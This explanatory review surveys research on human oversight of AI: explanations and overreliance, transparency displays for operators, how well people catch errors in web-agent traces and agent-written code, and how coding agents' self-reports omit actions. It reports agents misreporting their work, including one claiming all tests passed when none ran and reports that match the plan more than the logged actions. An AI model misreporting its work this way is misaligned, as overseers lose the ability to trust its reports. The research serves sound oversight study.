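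The calculation added the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants who saw the calculation had the information they needed to notice this, but in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they corrected the price less than participants who saw only the result. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices typical of the US as a whole.

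The one benefit of seeing the calculation was that people shown the two-fact version were the best at predicting the model's price. On ordinary apartments, though, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the result of the eight-fact version, and both groups would have done better to follow it. People who saw the calculation with all eight facts made the worst estimates, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

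Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures distracted people from the apartment, and two further experiments fit this idea. In one, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned of the model, and those who then saw its calculation corrected the error as well as those who didn't. In the other, half of 800 people saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw the calculation again corrected the price less than those who didn't. People who were warned corrected the price more, and seeing the calculation made no significant difference to their corrections.

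Pointing out the odd fact helped participants more than explaining the model in full. But the researchers had chosen the odd apartments themselves, whereas a real system would miss some unusual cases. The participants were also laypeople, and specialists might have made better use of the calculation.

Later research has mostly confirmed that explanations do not reliably reduce overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) note in *To Trust or to Think* that some studies suggest explanations make it worse. Researchers have since identified conditions in which explanations do help.

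### Longer answers and more confident readers

A language model can write as long an explanation as anyone asks for. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how such explanations affect readers. They showed 301 people in the US answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. These models are now old, but the experiment is mainly about the people reading the answers.

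With the models' usual explanations, participants could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Participants scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information that the models had about their own errors.

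A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the length of the explanations. Some answers included only a statement of certainty, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and had a median length of nine words. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115. People's confidence rose with each increase in length. Their AUC was 0.57 for the shortest answers and 0.54 for the long ones, and the statistical analysis favoured length having no effect on AUC.

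An explanation's statement of certainty was more useful than its length. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, for example where "I am not sure" accompanied an answer the model gave a low probability. In these cases, people were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. They were still no better at answering the questions themselves, because they seldom knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. That limitation matters less for an overseer who can send doubtful work back or pass it to a specialist.

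The questions were hard for these participants, who chose the model's answer 82% of the time. People who can't check an argument have to judge it mostly by how it sounds, so the result may not hold for experts reading about their own field. It does fit other evidence about laypeople. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked factual claims with the help of retrieved evidence, a model's explanation, or both. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when their judgement was wrong. Retrieved evidence made them more confident than explanations alone did, so explanations are not the only source of false confidence. People who spent longer on the task were hardly more accurate.

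### Reviews of people working with AI

The results of a single experiment may depend on the particular task or model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a much larger analysis of experiments with generative AI, and uses AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. The table gives differences measured in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

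| | 2024 review | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results combined | 370, from 74 papers | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments in which the AI gave explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over people alone |

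In a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the stronger one alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to this gap. The reviewers suggested that researchers pay less attention to both and more to how people and AI divide the work.

The 2026 result is only weak evidence that explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. They also report the link only for the comparison with people working alone. The comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, uses far fewer results (171) because most experiments did not test the AI by itself.

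Both reviews record whether the AI gave an explanation, which is little help in deciding how much detail an explanation should contain. They also combine many measures of performance, and good average performance can hide poor detection of errors. In an invented example, an AI gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. A reviewer accepts or rejects each piece of advice, first without explanations and then with explanations on a comparable set of cases.

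| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 12 | 5 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 81 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The explanations have raised the share of correct decisions from 72% to 81%, but the reviewer now catches 5 errors instead of 12. A study that reported only the share of correct decisions would make the explanations look like a success. They have mostly made the reviewer more likely to accept the AI's answers, which raises the overall score because the AI is usually right. Accepting every answer would have scored 80%. An organisation that employs overseers to catch the 20% of answers that are wrong would be worse off with the explanations.

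Explanations may therefore be associated with larger gains partly because they persuade people to follow an AI that outperforms them. Experiments can test this by measuring separately how often people follow correct and incorrect advice. Researchers have found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas links to sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones.

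### Explanations that leave the reader something to do

If people agree too easily with a complete explanation, an interface could make them do some of the thinking. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and her colleagues compared three cognitive forcing designs with two ordinary kinds of explanation and with no AI. People who used the forcing designs accepted less wrong advice than people who received ordinary explanations. But people least liked the designs that most reduced overreliance. The designs mainly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

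Sander de Jong and colleagues tried a gentler version in 2025, a partial explanation that leaves the reader a step to complete. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports that its effect also varied with people's need for cognition, and with the task's difficulty. Participants worked with the partial explanation when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion.

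This result is awkward for oversight, because overseers most need to think for themselves about hard cases. A partial explanation may do little to help an analyst who can't supply the missing step, but it may suit an experienced developer. For instance, the developer could see an agent's proposed change and its test results, then have to state which customers the change affects before reading the agent's answer. Nobody appears to have tested this approach.

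Most of this evidence also comes from single sessions. De Jong warns that people who see the same prompt every day may learn to respond without thinking, and that workplaces that measure speed give them a reason to do so. An analyst with 200 alerts to clear also has less patience than a volunteer in an hour-long lab study.

### Three levels of transparency for operators

Researchers who study pilots, drone operators and control-room crews have looked at a similar problem for decades, usually with more positive results. By transparency they mean that operators can see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. The best-known scheme, the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, comes from US military research and has three levels. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. *Agent Transparency, Situation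 Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) gives the example of a display for an autonomous member of a squad of soldiers. The last column of the table applies the same levels to the invented coding agent.

| Level | Question | Autonomous squad member | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it doing? | Its current resources | Deleting rows from the live customer database |
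| 2 | Why? | Its priorities as it follows the squad | Duplicates are slowing the report down |
| 3 | What does it expect to happen? | The effect on its future resources, and how uncertain this is | 1,312 rows will be gone, and the report will run in two seconds |

Most explanations of AI advice include only the second level. In the example, that level is reassuring, and the facts that would alarm a developer are in the first and third.

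Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, about half of them military. They found a general trend towards better performance and situation awareness, without extra mental workload, when operators responded to the automation's proposals or supervised it. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored the automation. More transparency did not consistently bring more benefit.

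Several later experiments used a task in which participants manage uncrewed vehicles. In the version described in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 students chose the better of two vehicles for each of 150 missions, and a map showed the routes the vehicles would take. In earlier experiments by the same team, transparency had improved accuracy by about 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.

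*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that participants with a highly transparent display were better at telling good advice from bad. They also made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and trusted the automation more. Stating the automation's confidence did not improve accuracy, consistent with weak results for confidence scores elsewhere. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, correct decisions were faster with high transparency (an average of 13.5 seconds, compared with 18 seconds with medium transparency) and workload was slightly lower. Trust depended on the automation's reliability, not its transparency. This is desirable because a display that raises trust regardless of reliability would encourage overreliance.

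### Tests with licensed nuclear crews

The participants closest to professional overseers are the licensed crews in Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), who worked in full-scale simulators of a nuclear power plant. In two experiments, displays showed the automation of individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions, and the crews appeared to perform better. In a third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays to show what it was doing, but the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about applying the transparency principle to automation that behaves like an agent.

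Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) were also sceptical about the three levels. Their report for the US Department of Energy, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed the experiments that had tested the model. Performance sometimes improved as predicted but did not rise steadily from level to level. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Some results on trust were convincing, while others held for only part of the data. The displays' designers had also disagreed about which information belonged to which level, so two experiments on "level 2" could be testing different things.

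These criticisms do not justify hiding what automation does. The same report discusses the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Its developers had intended it to work out of the pilots' sight, and Skraaning and colleagues treat the accidents as a failure of transparency. A pilot who doesn't know a system exists can't oversee it, however good the rest of the display is.

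### Why the two kinds of research disagree

The disagreement comes partly from how much work it takes to check an explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that in earlier experiments, checking the AI's reasoning often took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone answering a question about a text has to read either the text or the AI's explanation, so reading the explanation saves little effort. People then tend to skip both and accept the AI's answer.

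*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested this in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), written directions through the maze did not reduce overreliance, but a highlighted route did, especially when the maze was hard. It is much quicker to see whether a highlighted line runs through a wall than to follow written directions.

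The trade-off can be put as a simple inequality. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, q the share of wrong outputs that a check reveals, L the cost of accepting a wrong output and c the cost of the check. Checking is worth the effort if

p × q × L > c

Suppose 1 output in 50 is wrong, a check reveals half of the errors, and an error that gets through takes five hours to repair. A check then saves three minutes of repairs on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. An explanation that takes one minute to read is worth reading, but one that takes ten minutes is not, even though it might reveal an error. A longer explanation takes more time to read, so it has to reveal more errors to be worthwhile. Oversight also gets harder as systems improve, because rarer errors justify less time on each check.

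The coding agent's statement that it deleted duplicates because they slowed the report down is quick to read, but to check it, the developer has to compare the deleted rows with the rest of the database, which is most of the original job. A longer statement of the agent's reasons would not reduce that work. A list that puts each deleted row next to the row it supposedly duplicates would contain far more detail than the statement, but it would let the developer check twenty pairs in a couple of minutes.

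Many of the operator displays resemble this list. An operator can compare a route on a map with the terrain and the mission, while a paragraph from a language model is an argument for an answer and can be equally fluent whether the answer is right or wrong. This probably explains much of the difference between the two bodies of research, although no experiment has compared the two kinds of detail on the same task with the same people.

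What the reader knows also matters. The nuclear crews were licensed, and the students had 150 missions in which to learn what a good recommendation looked like. Steyvers and colleagues' participants were answering questions they mostly could not have answered alone. In the 2024 review, people who were better at a task than the AI gained from working with it, by 0.46 standard deviations over the AI or themselves alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One team used the same design for two tasks that show the contrast:

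| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, extra detail is most useful to overseers who could do the work themselves, a group that shrinks as AI systems improve. But training may not be the whole explanation. The 2024 review found no significant difference between types of participant, while the 2026 analysis found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than others did.

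In the third nuclear experiment, licensed crews with dedicated displays did not benefit, and neither training nor visible facts explain why. That experiment is the closest of these to overseeing an AI agent, since the automation carried out a series of steps on its own. Results for today's agents are somewhat similar. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a redesigned display helped people find a web agent's errors faster but did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate.

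## Can people find an agent's mistakes from its trace?

In recent experiments, people who checked an AI agent's work missed between about a third and three fifths of its less obvious mistakes, although they had access to everything they needed to find them. Redesigned traces mostly made people faster and more confident. Information that a list of steps usually leaves out, such as what the agent had assumed, seems to have helped them find mistakes.

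### A guessed ticket price

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent browses the web, runs code and edits files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The system's trace lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

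The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket. In six attempts it estimated the price and carried on, and only three participants noticed. Such a guess is easy to miss because the answer is a single sum of money. If an adult ticket costs a, a youth ticket costs y, the passes cost m and the two-year-old gets in free, the saving is

4 × (2a + y) − m

If the agent's guess for y is $5 too low, the saving comes out $20 too low but still looks plausible. The arithmetic is correct, so rechecking it won't reveal the error. The guess is visible only as a step in the trace, and many participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Even the three participants who noticed the guess did not get the right answer.

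The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Two participants noticed this, one because the system prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

In one of the other two tasks, a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order read in the trace that three items were in the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The other task was to collect all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website. In most of the failed attempts, the agent did not scroll down to the relevant section. A reader can't see this mistake in a list of the agent's actions, because the list doesn't include actions the agent failed to take.

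Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer seemed wrong. Drill-downs work poorly here because people have no reason to open them when the answer looks plausible. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The researchers chose tasks that sometimes went wrong, so the 10 failures in 12 attempts don't estimate how often agents fail. The study shows that the person in charge can miss the sign of an error even when a complete trace contains it.

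### Flowchart, cited text or list of requirements

Since the full trace was too long, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays, all linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A cited text justified the answer and briefly described the process, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshot.
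- A list of requirements and assumptions largely ignored the order of events. Requirements were conditions that the answer had to meet, with a tick next to each one the agent had met. Assumptions were choices the agent had made without instructions, for instance that a family buying museum passes did not want to bring guests.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could still open the full trace.

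| Display | Faulty answers judged correctly | Sound answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Cited text | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

The list did best on both faulty and sound answers, so it did not simply make people more suspicious. But the sample is small. If the 23 judgements are treated as independent, the 95% intervals for the flowchart (about 22% to 59%) and the list (about 45% to 81%) overlap.

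The flowchart and the list were also shown with different questions. The faulty answers shown with the flowchart were about family hikes in Yellowstone and files of the dog genome, while those shown with the list were about gyms near a park and near a museum. Some of the difference in results between the displays may therefore come from the questions.

People also spent about a third longer on answers shown with the list, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited text. Some found the list confusing because it made the agent's process hard to follow. The confusion may have helped them by sending them to the evidence, but the study can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the extra reading.

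### Why a reasonable-looking process misleads

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Others thought it was logical for the agent to start on a certain website or follow its plan.

Agents can plan well and still fail to carry out the plan. A box labelled "find youth ticket price" looks the same in a flowchart whether the agent read the price on the aquarium's website or made it up. The flowchart therefore gives the reader good evidence about the plan, which may be fine, but almost none about the step that failed.

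An invented example shows how little a sensible process can prove. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and its steps look reasonable in 95% of the runs that end in a right answer and 80% of those that end in a wrong one. After seeing reasonable steps, an overseer should still put the chance of an error at

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95) ≈ 46%

This chance of an error is barely below the 50% the overseer started with. Suppose the overseer sees a screenshot of the youth price on the official website, and that such a screenshot exists for 90% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones. The chance of an error falls to 10%. The screenshot is much stronger evidence than the description of the process because a faulty run is much less likely than a correct one to produce it.

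Screenshots also misled some participants, who accepted wrong answers because supporting evidence was present. When several screenshots supported one point, participants did not always look at all of them.

An overseer still needs to know something about the process. One participant found an error by noticing that a step was missing from the flow of decisions. The agent had never read the hiking reviews to see whether the reviewer had children. People who know how they would do a task can notice such a gap, but only if they compare the agent's steps with their own instead of just asking whether the steps make sense.

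### Faster checks and more confidence

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that put the list of requirements and assumptions below the full trace and linked each entry to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this remained unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were faulty.

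| | Ordinary trace | Combined display | Effect (Hedges' g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence in wrongly accepted answers (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are very wide, so the combined display may have made judgements anywhere from about half a standard deviation worse to almost a full one better. The interval for time also includes zero, so it is uncertain whether the display made checking faster. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero, and it was calculated as if every rating were independent, although the same person could contribute two.

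The rise from 73% to 77% amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages show that people rejected 13 of the 24 faulty answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements were on sound answers, which people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace. The new display would therefore have saved overseers time but would not have helped them catch more errors.

It might also have lost a useful warning. The table below shows how confident people were, on average, in different kinds of judgement.

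| Judgement | Ordinary trace | Combined display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a faulty answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People who accepted a faulty answer after seeing the ordinary trace tended to have doubts about it. With the combined display, those who accepted a faulty answer were as confident as those who accepted a sound one, so a manager could no longer have used low confidence to decide which answers to recheck.

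The green ticks are a possible cause. The researchers wrote the entries by hand from the trace, so the list showed a tick even when the agent had wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant said they could check single facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

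*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) reports an independent experiment that found much the same pattern. The researchers first examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps (3.09 of 12.26 on average) were evidence for the agent's answer. The rest were page loading, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their system uses a language model to pick out the relevant pages and opens them as live web pages, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place.

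Fourteen people then checked eight answers, half with this system and half with a display that gave the answer and links to its sources. They could read the agent's steps in both. When they reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds with the new system and 168 with the links. They submitted the right answer 82% of the time with the new system and 75% with the links, but the difference was not significant. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with the new system and 17 of 28 with the links. Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with the new system and 4.82 with the links.

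That increase is much larger than the gain in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants only checked whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, without looking closely at whether those steps were right. Cutting a trace down to the evidence seems to save time and removes material that nobody needs, but in these results it did not help people catch many more errors.

### Seventy-one hidden defects

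People who check a web agent's answer often don't know the facts behind it, whereas programmers checking an agent's code can at least run it. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well 36 programmers used this advantage.

A coding agent wrote short Python functions for the participants. Each participant received two functions with a hidden defect, two with an obvious defect and two with none. Participants could submit their work only after it passed automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. The functions with hidden defects passed the checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden-defect tasks with a recorded result. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks they got wrong, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

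The researchers used recordings of what participants did to trace where each attempt had stopped.

| Stage reached | Tasks | What happened to those that went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a hidden defect | 71 | 6 relied on the automatic checks alone |
| Did some extra checking | 65 | 23 checked only in a general way |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 looked at a risk unrelated to the defect |
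| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 did not recognise what it meant |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed it | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which makes 28.

Hardly anyone skipped checking. More than half of the failures (23 of 43) came from people whose only checks were things like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Once participants saw a result that exposed the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases, so the main difficulty was knowing what to test.

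### The refund test

One function added up what each gym member owed. It was supposed to count approved charges, ignore cancelled ones and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds too. The amounts in this table are invented, but the defect is the one in the experiment.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| A charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
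| A charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

A participant could run the first two tests a hundred times with different amounts and never see the defect. The second test sensibly targets cancellations, which are a risk in this task. Finding the defect takes only one test, but that test must include a refund.

Nine of 12 participants caught this defect, the most for any function, though they spent an average of only 6.1 minutes on the task. In another function, which merged overlapping gym classes, the agent also merged back-to-back ones, so a class from 9 to 10 and one from 10 to 11 became a single class. Participants spent 8.7 minutes on this function, but only one of 12 caught the defect. To see it, they had to think of testing two classes where one started exactly when the other ended.

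Across the whole experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time went into making the repair, so the difference does not show that slower checking finds more defects.

The second half of the experiment gives better evidence that the quality of checks matters. By then, participants had seen the results of their first three tasks. They were no more likely to do extra checking than before (91%, compared with 92%), yet they fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. More of their checks produced a result that exposed the defect, although this increase was not statistically significant on its own. They were also clearly better at recognising what such results meant. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

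An obvious failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with sound code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is at most weak evidence that a single success can restore an overseer's trust.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost a point higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. The ratings are useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves highly were not more thorough than others.

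The tasks were short, and the researchers planted the defects, so the 39% may not apply to agents working on large programs. Skill also made a difference, though the groups were small. The six self-described beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### How experienced developers review agents

Developers at work have less time and more code to check than participants in laboratory studies. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents in their jobs. They found that much oversight happens before the agent starts. Developers list commands it must never run, agree on a plan with it, and split the work into pieces small enough to test. Few of them watch the agent while it works. Afterwards they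 review the result using four rules of thumb.

Some people read an agent's plan instead of the steps it took. One developer, who reads the plan and the result, said, "I don't care what it does in between." This saves a lot of reading if agents stick to their plans, but the same shortcut misled people who used the flowchart.

Others treat passing tests as proof that the code is right. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests captured every requirement. Writing such tests is difficult, as the refund function shows. Developers who rely on the agent's word that tests passed have even weaker evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a self-report in which an agent claimed that all tests had passed when it had run none.

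Developers also skim code, summaries and reasoning for anything that looks odd. When they know little about a programming language or library, they tend to trust the agent, even though their sense of what looks odd is least reliable then. One developer had released a feature in a language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But one developer, who was responsible for how the code fitted into a larger system, read and approved every line. Several were stricter with code that others would depend on than with prototypes.

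The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks. Skimming is a reasonable way to review a change to two files, but it is riskier when an agent has worked for hours and changed fifty.

### Assumptions, missing information and untested requirements

People in these studies complained that the trace was too long, but they also asked for more detail in some places. They mostly wanted information that a record of completed actions does not contain.

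In the comparison of the three displays, participants praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. An assumption often marks a point where the right answer depends on the person. For example, ticket prices at the aquarium varied by day, and one participant wanted the agent to use the average price, another the highest price and a third only weekend prices. More checking could not have settled which price the agent should have used. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants also welcomed a step-by-step display, but one complained that the agent had not explained why it chose one option over the others.

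Overseers also need to know what the agent looked for and did not find. One participant ranked the list of requirements first because it showed this, whereas the flowchart and the cited text gave an unjustified impression of confidence. In the aquarium task, a question mark next to "youth ticket price" would have shown people that the agent had not found that price, which the total concealed. Evidence pages can also reveal such gaps. When Zhang and colleagues examined an agent that had been asked for a wheelchair-accessible bar near a museum in Philadelphia, they found that it had answered from memory without consulting a page. A display of its evidence would have been empty, giving overseers a good reason to check the answer.

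For code, the most useful gap to show may be an untested requirement. One participant in the programming experiment noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the function ignored capital letters, tested this, and found the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools highlight such requirements. In the refund task, a line such as "Refunds reduce the total: not tested" would have shown directly which test was needed. No experiment has yet measured whether such highlighting works.

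There is still little evidence for any of the three kinds of detail, and some of it is discouraging. The combined display for Magentic-UI already listed assumptions and unknown requirements, but people caught no more faulty answers with it. The display may have helped people notice some errors while its green ticks led them to overlook others. A version that showed only the open questions, without the ticks, would be a useful comparison.

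The researchers in the Magentic-UI studies wrote the list by hand, but in practice a language model would usually write it, and people are not good at checking what a model writes about requirements. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are statements in code of what a function's result must satisfy. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations led to lower accuracy than good ones, and to higher confidence than no explanation.

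An overseer can avoid part of this problem by writing the requirements before the agent starts, when no finished answer can make them look satisfied. The software could then mark each requirement as unconfirmed until the log contains evidence that it was met. Assumptions are harder to check, because an agent can list only those it has recognised. In the invented database example, an agent that mistook the live database for the test copy would not have reported this as an assumption. A program that compared the address in the log with a list of the company's live systems could have shown the developer that the database was live.

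## What do AI-written summaries leave out?

Developers often read an agent's self-report first, and sometimes they read nothing else. Engineers design an ordinary display, such as a fuel gauge, before the machine runs, and can test it against what the machine does. But the language model that did the work also writes the self-report, so a mistake in the work can carry over into the report. For example, an agent that misreads a customer's currency will convert the invoices wrongly and then report that it has converted them. The agent doesn't write the log of its actions, so researchers can use the log to measure what a self-report leaves out.

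### Fifty-nine actions and four claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared coding agents' self-reports with logs of their actions in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used the agents on their own projects. About 83% of the sessions involved Claude Code. The logs contain 355,942 actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. The researchers used a language model to split each self-report into separate claims. They then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, using fixed rules and, where those failed, a model.

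Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

The reports left out an average of 90.6% of the actions across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims.

Recoverability is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. A language model read each report and listed the actions it implied, using six broad types such as "read", "write" and "execute". The researchers compared this list with the log:

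F1 = 2 × (actions in both) / (actions in the list + actions in the log)

The average score was 0.20, so a reader would recover about a fifth of the log. The median was only 0.14.

Both results depend heavily on length. A report with four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions under these rules, so its omission can't be below 93%, however well the agent chose the claims. A reader who correctly lists four of the 59 actions scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13. A claim such as "renamed the function in all thirty files" counts as one action, although it describes thirty.

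A developer might recover more than the model did. The researchers told the model not to add steps that any competent agent would probably have taken, but a developer knows that an agent usually reads a file before editing it. However, the score covers only types of action, so a reader who correctly infers that the agent ran a command gets full credit without knowing which command.

### Why omission alone is no fault

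A summary has to omit some of the 59 actions, or it would be as long as the log, so it matters which ones it omits. Suppose 58 of the actions are routine and one deletes customer records. A report that mentions the deletion and three edits omits 93% of the actions, as does a report that mentions four edits, but only the first would lead the developer to check the deletion.

In SWE-chat, 1,148 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't give a separate omission rate for these commands, though it would be more useful to an overseer than the overall rate.

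The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed code the agent had written. Nearly all reports are thin, so a manager couldn't find the sessions that need checking by looking for thin reports.

### Drift towards the plan

Many agents state a plan before they act, and overseers can compare that plan with the log and the self-report. An invented session shows how the comparison works.

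| Record | Steps |
|---|---|
| Plan | Read the settings, edit the code, run the tests |
| Log | Read the settings, edit the code, edit the code again |
| Self-report | Edited the code, ran the tests |

Divergence is the share of planned steps that do not appear in the log in the planned order. Here it is one third, because the agent never ran the tests. The researchers' "repair index" is the share of reported steps that fit the plan, in order, minus the share that fit the log, in order. Both steps in this report fit the plan but only one fits the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5, or +0.5. A positive index means the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the logged work.

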